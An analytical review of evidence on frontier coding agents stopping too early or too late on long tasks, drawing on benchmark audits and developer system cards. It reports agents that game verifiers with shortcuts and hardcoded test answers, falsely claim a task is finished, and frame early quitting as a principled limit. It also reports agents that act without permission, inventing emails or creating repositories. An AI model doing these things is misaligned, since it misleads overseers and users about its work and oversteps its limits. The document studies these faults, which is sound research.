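Even so, preventing early exits alone might not have raised the pass rate much. If the agents had continued in all 124 runs and passed as often as in the other 566, about seven more runs would have passed, raising the rate from 4.3% to 5.3%. This estimate is crude, because the tasks agents quit may be easier or harder than the rest. But many agents that stopped early would probably have run out of time instead, and runs that timed out had average scores of only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model.

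In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set much larger jobs. The 20 tasks include writing a C compiler and building a working copy of the chat service Slack. The researchers estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They gave the agents two to ten hours, depending on the task, without telling them the limit. Each of 13 combinations of model and harness attempted every task five times, for 1,300 runs. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs.

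To find out why runs failed, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read the record of each failure and choose a main cause from a list of 14. They then used fixed rules to reduce the 14 causes to five.

| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure: the submitted work is broken or wrong | 219 | 41.6% |
| Timeout | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% |
| Premature termination: the agent stopped before completion | 40 | 7.6% |
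| Poor self-verification: the agent's own checks were inadequate | 21 | 4.0% |

These 526 failures come from ten of the 20 tasks and include none from the five that ask for a complete product. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) is a later extension built around that kind of task. Desai and colleagues started with 746 failed runs and removed 141 in which the software crashed before the agent acted and 79 with too little evidence. The main experiment included only 650 runs of those ten tasks, so some of the 746 must come from additional runs. The 7.6% is therefore a share of these 526 failures and can't be converted into a rate for the 1,300 runs.

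Premature termination is also a narrower category than early exit. Each failure has a single label, and reward hacking, poor self-verification and implementation failure take precedence over it. If an agent stops after three of its ten hours and submits a program with half the features missing, the run can count as an implementation failure. Only the 165 timeouts were clearly not ended by the agent. Early exits could therefore make up from 8% to 69% of these failures, depending on how many of the other runs the agents ended themselves.

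### How much work remained

Of the 124 early exits in the first audit, 14 were false finishes, with scores of at least 0.75. Seven of these came from one task, in which the agent acts as a lawyer on four matters and works through 70 stages and about 600 documents. If those agents had answered every stage and could not go back, they had nothing left to do and lost marks for wrong answers rather than for quitting. With so few false finishes, one unusual task can double the count.

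The other 110 early exits scored below 0.75. Models' average scores at early exits ranged from 0.11 to 0.51. Li and colleagues argue that early exits often show weak self-verification, because the agent stops before it has satisfied the hidden tests. That is plausible for an agent that stops at 0.90, but one that stops at 0.11 may have already identified the work as unfinished, as may have happened in qwen3.7-max's 65-second run. The audit records that the agent ended the run and what the work scored, but researchers would have to read the closing messages to learn what the agent claimed.

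Desai and colleagues describe an example of premature termination in which the agent had nearly finished the task. Claude Opus 4.7 had written a C compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests, and it submitted the compiler with two known failures. It scored 0 because the benchmark requires every test to pass. The same share of passing tests would have been enough on a benchmark with a pass mark of 0.95.

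In another run, Claude Opus 4.7 was extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a code format that web browsers can run. It wrote its own test program, which reported 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted the work with full confidence. The official tests were stricter and included cases that its test program had wrongly accepted. Desai and colleagues label this run poor self-verification, although it also fits the definition of a false finish.

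In 524 of the 526 failures, GPT-5.5 found some weakness in how the agent had validated its work. Desai and colleagues infer that better testing could plausibly have exposed the faults before submission. However, a weakness found in nearly every failure cannot explain why one run stopped early and another timed out. The classification also leaves out successful runs, in which agents may have tested their work just as poorly.

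*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* found that Claude Opus 5 rated its own results on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, 11 to 15 points too low, while GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own 7 points too high. An agent that underrates its work could keep checking it after it is finished, and one that overrates its work could stop too soon, but self-ratings alone do not show that either happens.

### Shortcuts in place of the work

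An agent can also cut a long task short by submitting something that only looks finished. To find such cases, Desai and colleagues used a language model to help analyse all 1,300 runs. The model gave each run a suspicion score from 0, for honest work, to 1, for a deliberate attempt to bypass the verifier. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut, such as probing the verifier. In 132 runs (10.2%), the agent submitted a shortcut, and none of these runs earned any reward.

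| Model | Runs | Attempted a shortcut | Submitted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

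GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 96 of the 132 submitted shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.8 tried shortcuts in nine runs but submitted only one.

Finding no successful shortcuts doesn't show that none succeeded, because one that got past both the verifier and the judging model would have looked like a legitimate pass. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. They had also found and fixed 12 exploits before releasing the benchmark. A training environment with weaker protection would probably have rewarded some of the shortcuts that agents tried.

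Shortcuts, like early quitting, save effort. Runs with an attempted exploit used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs at the same task. Some shortcuts also start when the agent judges that the task is too large. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, in another programming language. The reference version has about 216,000 lines. After about 25 steps, the agent concluded that it could not do the job honestly and planned a way around the tests instead of reporting that it could not finish, which would have scored 0.

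Other agents take a shortcut only after a long effort. On the C compiler task, an agent running GPT-5.5 worked for about 513 steps, then gave up on the missing language features and made its program output the answers the visible tests expected. The verifier detected this and gave the run a score of 0.

The same model can often quit early and often hack its reward. Among the classified failures of GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, 15% were premature terminations, the highest share for any combination of model and harness, and 24% were reward hacking. The ranking is uncertain because the combinations averaged about 40 classified failures each, and 15% of 40 is only six runs. Each failure has only one label, so these shares cannot show how often the agent did both in the same run.

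In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes how the two faults can combine. While training and evaluating large coding agents, Fu saw an agent reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the task done as soon as they passed. The agent stopped early because it was aiming for the grader's approval, as the theory predicts when a verifier is shallow. Fu observed this in practice but does not report how often it happens.

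### Working on after the code is correct

*Termination Lag* measures how long agents keep working after they have solved a task. The researchers saved the agent's changes after every step of a software repair and later ran the official tests on each distinct version. The agents never saw the results, so the measurement did not affect when they stopped.

The lag is the number of steps an agent takes after its code first passes, also given as a percentage of all steps in the run. An agent that first has correct code at step 30 and stops at step 50 has a lag of 20 steps, or 40%. The table gives medians for runs that ended with correct code. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 repair tasks in nine programming languages.

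| Model | Benchmark | Steps after the first correct version | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder | SWE-bench Multilingual | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | SWE-bench Verified | 6 | 36% |

Qwen3-Coder could take up to 100 steps and Laguna-XS.2 up to 250, so these limits may explain part of the difference between them. The lag also appeared in a second harness, where Qwen3-Coder's median lag was 12 steps, or 37% of the run.

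Agents spent 48 to 63% of the extra steps on checks such as running tests, and another 15 to 29% on reading files and searching the code. Some of this work is necessary because the agent cannot see the official tests and must check for itself whether the code is right. A perfect stopping rule could save at most these extra steps, and a realistic rule would save fewer.

Always submitting the first edit would be a poor rule. Among Qwen3-Coder's runs on SWE-bench Verified that ever reached a correct version, the first edit was already correct in 82%. The model solved 43.8% of all tasks, but would have solved about 36% if it had submitted every first edit. For Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Multilingual, the same rule would have cut the success rate from 48% to about 25%. Continuing to test wastes steps when the first edit is correct, but gives the agent a chance to fix a wrong one.

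Agents that keep working after reaching correct code may also break it. Across the settings tested, they did so and submitted a wrong version in 1 to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct one. More often, they broke the code and then restored it, as Laguna-XS.2 did in 31% of such runs on SWE-bench Multilingual. Each extra step also uses more tokens than earlier ones, because by the end of a typical solved run the history sent to the model was 28 to 78% longer than when the code first passed.

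Desai and colleagues found little sign that more work led to more success on multi-hour tasks. When they ranked each task's runs by tokens used, the fifth with the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth with the most passed 8.3%. In many long runs the agent repeated itself, in one case making the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest streak of identical calls grew.

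These comparisons are evidence against using run length as a measure of useful persistence, but they do not show that agents would do better by stopping sooner. Failure may cause long runs, rather than the reverse, because a stuck agent keeps using tokens after a successful one could have stopped.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The headline figures of 19%, 7.6% and 35–60% measure different things.

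| | Li and colleagues | Desai and colleagues | *Termination Lag* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rate counts | Failures in which the agent ended the run | Failures with premature termination as the main cause | Steps after the first correct version |
| Denominator | 660 failed runs | 526 failed runs | All steps in each solved run |
| Limit | 90 minutes | 2 to 10 hours, hidden from the agent | 100 to 250 steps |
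| Harness | Terminus-2, with Codex for one model | Terminus-2 and four commercial products | OpenHands, with one check in mini-SWE-agent |
| Basis for classification | How the run ended, and its score | GPT-5.5's reading of the run, then fixed rules | Official tests on saved versions |

Early exits can make up a larger share of an agent's failures even if the agent quits no more often. Suppose an agent quits early in 10 of 100 runs and times out in 30, so early exits are 25% of its failures. If a faster version still quits early in 10 runs but times out in only 10, early exits are 50% of its failures. Measuring early exits as a share of all runs avoids this problem. The median lag between solving a task and stopping covers only solved runs, so it leaves out early exits. It would be close to zero for an agent that quit early in half its runs and stopped promptly after solving the rest.

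Time limits also affect how many early exits a benchmark records. An agent that tends to quit after two hours will have no early exits on a 90-minute test, because the harness stops it first. With a three-hour limit, the same agent would appear to quit early often. Limits vary widely between benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks with up to 20 hours for each run. A longer limit can also turn timeouts into passes, so whether the early-exit rate rises or falls depends on the agent.

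Whether the agent knows the time limit also matters. Desai and colleagues note that an agent might plan its work and its final checks differently if it knew whether it had two hours or ten, and that FrontierSWE disclosed its budget. Agents are not good at tracking time without help. In *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, Claude Code and Codex predicted how long a task would take, carried it out, and then estimated how long it had taken. Their error doubled when researchers removed traces of timestamps. An agent that submits partial work under a hidden limit may be quitting early, or it may be making sure it has submitted something before an unknown deadline. Submitting partial work would be harder to justify if the agent could see that it had four hours left.

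The harness can change an agent's behaviour as much as the choice of model does. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus-2 and 4.8 million in Codex. Reward hacking accounted for 57% of its classified failures in Terminus-2 (24 of 42) and 24% in Codex. The model's training cannot explain these differences, because both harnesses ran the same model.

Even the wording of a choice affects whether an agent stops. Ramp Labs, the research group of a financial-software company, asked coding agents to choose between a larger token budget and ending their work. The agents chose to continue 97% of the time when continuing was the default, but 79% of the time when the options were presented neutrally. A developer who changed the harness and the model at the same time could easily credit training with an 18-point difference that came from a small edit to the instructions.

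Finally, the method of classification affects the result. Li and colleagues can count early exits automatically because the harness records whether the agent or the time limit ended a run. Desai and colleagues need to know why a run failed, which is harder to determine, and they rely on GPT-5.5 alone to judge it. GPT-5.5's own failures were among those it labelled, and the researchers did not check whether another model would have agreed. If GPT-5.5 tended to label unfinished programs as broken rather than abandoned, the reported premature-termination rate would be too low.

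### The missing link to training

The three audits test finished models and don't vary how they were trained, so a high rate of early exits could come from short training tasks, a shallow verifier, instructions in the harness, or an inability to find the next step, which BABA-Bench reports for most of its incomplete cases. The rate could also fall without agents becoming more persistent. If training only made an agent slower, more runs would reach the time limit before the agent could quit.

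It is also unclear from the audits whether the same model stops too soon on long tasks and too late on short ones, because none of the five models in *Termination Lag* appears in either of the other two audits. Task length might explain why the faults differ, but so might the models, the harnesses, or the decision to measure only solved runs.

A more informative benchmark would combine the methods. Researchers could save the agent's work after every step of a multi-hour task and later grade every saved version, including those from failed runs. Whenever the agent stopped on its own, they could also start several copies from that point with an instruction to continue. The grade at the stopping point would give S, the reward for stopping, and the average final grade of the copies would estimate C, the reward for continuing. The agent probably stopped too soon if C is well above S, while a C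 below S suggests that more work would probably have lowered the grade.

To measure the effect of long-horizon training, the researchers would need to run this test on one model before and after that training, with the same harness and the same disclosed time limit. They would also need to count handbacks that correctly explain why a task cannot continue, since a benchmark with only solvable tasks scores every handback as a failure.

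## Successive models on the same tests, 2024 to 2026

If long-horizon training cures early quitting, newer models should quit early less often than older ones on the same test. In an early comparison, giving up too soon made up a larger share of the newer model's failures than of the older model's. In later tests, some newer models make more progress before they stop, but this does not mean that they stop early less often.

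### GPT-4 and o1

The early comparison comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested a series of models on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. They then took a random sample of failed runs from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) and o1 (December 2024), and gave each failure a single label.

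| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Premature abandonment means the agent gave up partway through and submitted either a nonsensical answer or work it had not checked. Often it had not yet read all the code or information it needed. The category is narrower than early exit, which also includes runs the agent ended by submitting a wrong answer after a reasoning error.

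Abandonment rose from 26% of GPT-4's failures to 50% of o1's. With about 30 failures per model, a gap of that size is near the limit of what chance could produce. Part of the rise also comes from o1 rarely repeating a failing command, as GPT-4 often did. Without those failures, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 remaining failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%).

o1 also failed less often. On HCAST, the set that supplied 97 of the tasks, GPT-4 succeeded 30% of the time and o1 54%. If the sampled failures are typical of that set, GPT-4 abandoned about 18% of all its runs and o1 about 23%. Those estimates are too close to show a change in either direction. The likeliest reading is that o1 got better at avoiding other kinds of failure while abandonment stayed roughly as common as before.

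Kwa and colleagues suggest that o1's failures may have involved harder tasks, or that the difference may be a quirk of the model. The harness also changed. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time, and the harness carried it out. For o1, the harness collected six proposed commands at each step, had the model score them, and carried out the highest-scoring one. A proposal to submit would therefore have needed the highest score, which could make stopping more or less likely.

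On one task, a misleading clue often led o1 to give up early. The agent had to find a fact in "the AR report" in a collection of files. o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the document was named the "ARA report", and guessed. It succeeded 34% of the time. The researchers then scrambled the file names and removed the report's name from the question. o1 searched more widely and succeeded 50% of the time, even though the change raised the time humans needed from 24 minutes to 53. Training an agent on longer tasks would help here only if it also taught the agent to search again after the first search failed.

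These figures are not comparable with those from later audits. METR gave its agents enough tokens for their success rates to level off, and its labels do not include timeouts. Li and colleagues cut runs off after 90 minutes, so timeouts dominated the failures they classified in 2026. Early exits made up 19% of those failures, while abandonment made up half of o1's, but the difference does not show that early quitting has more than halved.

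### What METR's time horizon measures

The METR study also introduced the time horizon, which is easy to mistake for the length of time an agent can work alone. It is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates it by fitting this formula to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the typical time taken by the humans who completed the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the number in brackets is 0 and the probability of success is 50%.

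The formula for the time horizon does not include the agent's own working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the measure, gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes, so GPT-4 has about even odds of completing a task that takes a human 4 minutes, whether the model spends ten seconds or an hour on it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI systems can quickly do some things that would take humans an extremely long time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study that extrapolates METR's trend, states that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

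METR's human participants could be paid for up to eight hours per task, but the method METR uses for AI models gives them a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, partly because their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up on a hard task and move on to one where they expected to earn more.

Early quitting lowers the time horizon because every abandoned task counts as a failure. But the horizon can rise for other reasons. It grew from 8.6 minutes for GPT-4 1106 to 39 minutes for o1, while METR's sample shows no fall in abandonment. A longer horizon is evidence that an agent can complete harder tasks, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent gives up on the tasks it fails.

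Cheating makes the measure even harder to interpret. METR's June 2026 measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol has three values, one for each way of scoring runs where the agent cheated. Suppose an agent attempts a four-hour task 100 times, succeeds honestly in 40 runs, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the runs with cheating are excluded. If results on other tasks followed the same pattern, the horizon would be below, above or exactly four hours, respectively. An agent that cheats to avoid the intended work may have given up on it, so counting cheating as success could mean counting a kind of quitting as success.

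### Successive versions within one family

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench allows closer comparisons because Li and colleagues gave successive versions of several models the same tasks and time limit, and ran nearly all of them in the same harness. Among the GPT models, only GPT-5.3 Codex ran in a different harness, OpenAI's own, so comparing it with its successors would mix the effects of the model and the harness.

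The clearest difference in stopping is between two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Kimi K2.6 stopped early, its work scored an average of 0.11, compared with 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code. Li and colleagues interpret this as K2.7 Code stopping later, after it has completed a substantial part of the task.

This doesn't show that the newer model stopped early less often. Suppose an older agent quits four runs, each with a score of 0.11. Its successor quits the same four at the same scores, and also quits four others at 0.91. The average score at exit rises from 0.11 to 0.51, even though the number of early exits has doubled. The average could also rise because the newer agent continues with the runs that the older one quit at low scores, and the only remaining exits are from nearly finished work. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how many exits there were and on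 which tasks they happened.

The averages also depend on few runs, because the models whose failures Li and colleagues classified had about eight early exits each. One of Kimi K2.7 Code's early exits scored 0.92, on a task to speed up the database program DuckDB. If the model had eight early exits, leaving out that one would lower its average from 0.51 to 0.45.

Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 across all its runs, so the runs it quit had made less progress than its average run. It may have quit when it was stuck or before it could make progress. Training for persistence would help more in the second case. The newer model also specializes in coding, so the two are not versions of the same general-purpose product.

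The pass counts for six pairs add a little information:

| Family | Earlier model: tasks passed | Later model: tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.4: 1 | GPT-5.5: 7 |
| GPT | GPT-5.5: 7 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7 |
| GLM | GLM 5.1: 2 | GLM 5.2: 1 |
| Grok | Grok 4.20: 0 | Grok 4.5: 13 |
| Kimi | Kimi K2.6: 0 | Kimi K2.7 Code: 3 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.6 Plus: 1 | Qwen3.7 Max: 2 |

Each model attempted each task once, so gains or losses of one to three tasks could easily be due to chance. Grok improved far more, and its average score rose from 0.10 to 0.51. Grok 4.5 passed 13 of the 46 tasks, so it can have quit early on at most 33. That limit is too high to show whether it quit early less often than its predecessor.

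Average run length doesn't reliably show how often an agent quits, so exits have to be counted directly. GPT-5.5 averaged 208 steps per task, against 302 for GPT-5.4, and passed six more tasks. Its runs were probably shorter at least partly because it worked more efficiently. GPT-5.6 Sol was very close to GPT-5.5, averaging 214 steps and 71 minutes per task against 208 steps and 73 minutes. The two could still differ in how often they quit, since an agent that quit more often but worked longer in its other runs could have a similar average. MiniMax M3 averaged 90.0 minutes, the full limit, even though it ended some of its runs itself.

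Larger samples would make it easier to tell whether newer models quit early less often. If an older model quits early in 18% of its runs and a newer one in 9%, researchers would need roughly 220 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Li and colleagues have 46. Desai and colleagues used much longer tasks and ran each combination of model and harness 100 times, which is enough to detect only a larger drop.

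GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest share of premature terminations in that study, but the benchmark includes no earlier OpenAI model for comparison. It does include Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both run in the same version of Claude Code. Desai and colleagues have released their run records, so other researchers could count how often each of the two stopped with work remaining and time left.

### Whether newer models gain more by continuing

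An agent gains nothing by continuing to work once it has run out of useful ideas. Conffab's *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*, a summary of a talk, describes a comparison in which agents repeatedly tried to speed up a program for graphics processors. Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5 stopped finding improvements after about 800 tries, while their successors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1, continued to find them.

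The comparison measures progress rather than the decision to stop, but it helps explain why that decision might change. Once an agent reaches a plateau, it can expect to gain little by continuing, so handing the task back may be sensible. A newer model that plateaus later has reason to work longer, even if it judges when to stop in the same way as the older one. Stopping later in a test therefore doesn't always mean that a model is more persistent.

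The talk also warns that models often stop early and falsely claim to have finished, even when the prompt tells them to plan. This is a practitioner's observation without a rate for each model, so it cannot show a trend, but it suggests that newer models still have the problem.

### Launch claims of many hours

Announcements of new models often feature very long runs. BestHub's article on one launch, *Kimi K2.6 Open-Source Model Achieves 12-Hour Continuous Coding with 300 Parallel Agents*, reports that the model can work for 12 hours and make more than 4,000 tool calls on one task. In one of Moonshot's examples, the agent sped up a small language model from 15 to 193 tokens per second.

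Such figures are maxima, so they show that an agent can continue for that long on at least one task in at least one harness, but not how often it does so. If an agent has only a 5% chance of working usefully for 12 hours before it quits or gets stuck, a developer who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one such run to announce.

On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Kimi K2.6 passed none of the 46 tasks and abandoned some with an average score of 0.11. These results don't contradict the launch claim, because Moonshot's examples involved different tasks and probably a different harness. An agent making a program faster can also measure its progress after each change, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggle to judge their own work without such feedback.

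Running time is also a poor measure for comparing model generations. A slow model, or one that waits for a long computation, can run for 12 hours without making many decisions. An agent that does the same work in three hours would look less persistent in an announcement, although users would prefer it. To support a claim about early quitting, a developer would need to report how many runs it started, how many of them the agent ended itself, and how much work was left when it did.

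### What else changed between generations

A reliable fall in early exits could still have several causes. The table gives examples from Kwa and colleagues, Desai and colleagues, and the Ramp Labs experiment on wording.

| What can differ | Example | Why it could affect early quitting |
|---|---|---|
| The model's general ability | GPT-4 Turbo gave up after failing to fix a misplaced backslash, while a later Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered from a similar mess by rewriting the file | An agent that can get unstuck has less reason to stop |
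| Computation used while answering | o1 and o3 use more than earlier models | The agent has more opportunity to notice unfinished work |
| Context window | GPT-5.5 had 400,000 tokens in Codex and a million in Terminus-2 | The agent may lose sight of requirements when its history is cut |
| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 used a median of 4.4 million tokens per run in Terminus-2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code | Different software can lead the same model to do more or less work |
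| Effort spent on the harness | METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting its setup for o1, but made at most minor changes for most other models | Better instructions and tools can remove obstacles |
| Prompt | Agents in the Ramp Labs experiment chose to continue more often when that was the default | The wording can make continuing seem expected |

The harness can distort a comparison between models in either direction. In the study by Desai and colleagues, about a third of the tool calls in Terminus-2 repeated an earlier call from the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Terminus-2 was used in seven of the 13 combinations of model and harness but accounted for 63 of the 83 time-limit failures that the researchers examined. If a developer tested an old model in Terminus-2 and its successor in Claude Code, timeouts would probably fall and the share of failures caused by early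 exits would rise, regardless of how training had changed the model.

A larger context window alone doesn't seem to explain the results. Conffab reports that GLM 5.1, with a window of about 200,000 tokens, outperformed models with windows of a million. Window size may still have an effect, since those models differed in many other ways. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to vary the window of a single model.

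Long-horizon training may plausibly have contributed to progress since 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on final outcomes could explain why the time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete, may have grown faster from that year, though they say the gain could be a one-time boost from easy improvements. Their suggestion doesn't address whether models quit less often, and their only data on abandonment show no fall.

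Controlled experiments also give reason to be cautious about how much credit reinforcement learning gets. In *KLong*, the largest increase in running time came from imitating another model's runs, before reinforcement learning began. A company that used both methods between releases could easily credit reinforcement learning with a change that came mostly from imitation.

The comparisons between generations therefore cannot show how much of any change comes from long-horizon training. The effect could be large for some models and absent for others. Developers are best placed to separate the causes by testing a model before and after this training, because they often save intermediate versions, while outside researchers usually have access only to finished releases.

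## System cards, usage records and practitioners' accounts

Developers can watch a model during training and try it on their own work before outsiders get access. They publish some of what they find in system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe its tests and risks. Anthropic's cards contain complaints that Claude agents stop too soon and that they do more than the user asked. The company has measured over-eager actions more carefully than early stopping, so readers can't tell from its cards whether one rises as the other falls.

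### From "laziness" to over-eagerness

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025, calls the problem agentic "laziness". The term covers stopping work too early, giving incomplete answers and cutting corners. It is broader than early exit, because an agent can cut corners and still use its whole budget.

Anthropic also describes a remedy. As its models improved, their training runs more often filled the context window (200,000 tokens at release), so the company trained Haiku 4.5 with exact information about how much of the window it had used. The model learnt to wrap up near the limit and to keep reasoning when there was plenty of room left. Anthropic found that this, together with other measures, was effective at limiting laziness, but it doesn't report the size of the reduction or the effect of each measure.

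Giving the agent a token counter makes sense if a run that overflows the context window gets no reward. An agent that cannot tell whether it has used 50,000 tokens or 180,000 has a reason to submit early in both cases, while an agent with a counter needs to hurry only at 180,000.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published a month later, reports a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None believed it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Anthropic expected it to lack the coherence and self-direction needed for several weeks of work. These are opinions about ability, and an agent can fail at such a job without quitting early. Opus 4.5 also has an "effort" setting that lets users control how many tokens it uses, including on tool calls. A complaint that the agent stopped too soon is therefore hard to interpret unless the user says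 which setting was on.

Anthropic measures whether agents stop when they should. In one test, a model works on coding problems that are impossible by design until it gives up or cheats. In a second version, the prompt also includes instructions to report an infeasible task and not to write code that handles only the test cases. The results for Opus 4 and 4.1 come from Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5, and those for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from its card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. The two cards give identical figures for the two models they share, so the rows appear comparable.

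| Model | Cheated | Cheated when told to report impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 85% | 30% |
| Opus 4.1 | 80% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |

Without the extra instruction, Opus 4 correctly gave up on 15% of the impossible tasks and Opus 4.6 on 50%. The test contains no feasible tasks, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 also gave up more often on work it could have finished. A low rate of cheating may also reflect a lack of skill. Haiku 3.5, a much older and weaker model, cheated on only 33% of the tasks, and on 5% with the instruction.

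Opus 4.6 did worse on tasks that involved clicking through a graphical interface. Anthropic altered the software so that the intended route could not work, then counted how often the model worked around the obstacle without asking. When a task required forwarding an email that was not in the inbox, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a repository that did not exist, it created the repository and the issue. It did such things more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged them. But it was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to use the most blatant workarounds Anthropic had planted, such as credentials for bypassing a login page.

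Customers who tried early versions of Opus 4.6 said it was surprisingly thorough, sometimes more than they wanted. Their feedback doesn't show how often this happened, though a separate test supports their accounts. Anthropic ran the model through more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios and had Opus 4.5 grade its behaviour. Opus 4.6 checked its work more carefully than its predecessor, but on simple jobs, such as correcting three known values in a settings file, it occasionally spent far too long exploring the surrounding code.

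The same model could also stop too soon. In a review of several hundred thousand training runs, Anthropic found at least a few in which a version of Opus 4.6 claimed a programming task was complete because some of the tests had passed.

### Complaints about Opus 4.8

The clearest complaints of early stopping concern Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. People who tried it before release told Anthropic that it hesitated too much and often paused to ask unnecessary questions. Each such pause returns control to the user too early. The model also told users to go to bed, which Anthropic calls a strange recurring issue.

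Anthropic does not report how many people complained or how often the agent stopped. It says that none of the feedback was entirely new compared with past models, and that some of it did not match its own measurements. A complaint that appears in one system card but not another is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour is new.

A second description comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had review the draft of its alignment assessment. The review mentions a pattern, prominent inside the company, in which Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation. It also refers to evidence from Opus 4.8's internal activity suggesting that the model was aware it was taking a shortcut. Anthropic calls the review broadly reasonable, but it is one model's summary of internal reports about another and gives no count of cases.

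Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, had a better impression. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a round-up of reactions to the release, quotes him as writing that the model catches its own bugs "instead of declaring victory early". Cherny works for Anthropic, and he doesn't say how often this happens either. His remark may be compatible with the complaints, since an agent can check finished code well and still interrupt unfinished work with needless questions.

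Anthropic tested one kind of premature stopping, which it calls lazy investigation. It wrote small, misleading programs in which, for example, one function silently caps a value that another passes to it. The model had to predict the final value, which it could do reliably only by tracing the code through several files instead of guessing from the names. Opus 4.8 made no errors, while Opus 4.7 was wrong 25% of the time.

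The perfect score does not refute the complaints, which concern agents working on larger jobs. Tracing a value through a few files, as the test requires, takes minutes. Anthropic describes it and similar tests as relatively simple "toy" evaluations. Their contexts are short, and the company expects such failures mostly in long ones.

*The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness*, a practitioner's commentary on the Opus 4.8 card, reproduces a longer example. A user wanted to test a change to a billing system by running a scan and then checking the resulting charges. After more than a thousand turns, many spent fixing the environment, the agent got the scan to run. Mistaking this milestone for the end of the task, it announced that the scan was done and asked whether the user needed anything else. The user had to remind it that the purpose was to test the billing.

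Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports gains over Opus 4.8 in long-horizon knowledge work and no new concerning alignment properties. Neither finding shows whether Opus 5 quits early less often than Opus 4.8.

### Whether the two faults trade off

If training only made agents more or less inclined to continue, laziness and over-eagerness should move in opposite directions from one model to the next. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 seem to fit this prediction, since testers found Opus 4.6 too thorough and Opus 4.8 too hesitant. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 less over-eager than every previous Claude model on impossible tasks in a graphical interface, whether its instructions encouraged or discouraged this behaviour. Opus 4.8 also respected users' limits better than Opus 4.7 did in about 2,600 simulated sessions.

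However, this comparison sets measurements against remarks from pilot users, and the users of each model may have had different tasks and expectations. Anthropic also says the interface test used for Opus 4.8 was introduced with Mythos Preview, after Opus 4.6 came out, so results from the two cards may not be comparable.

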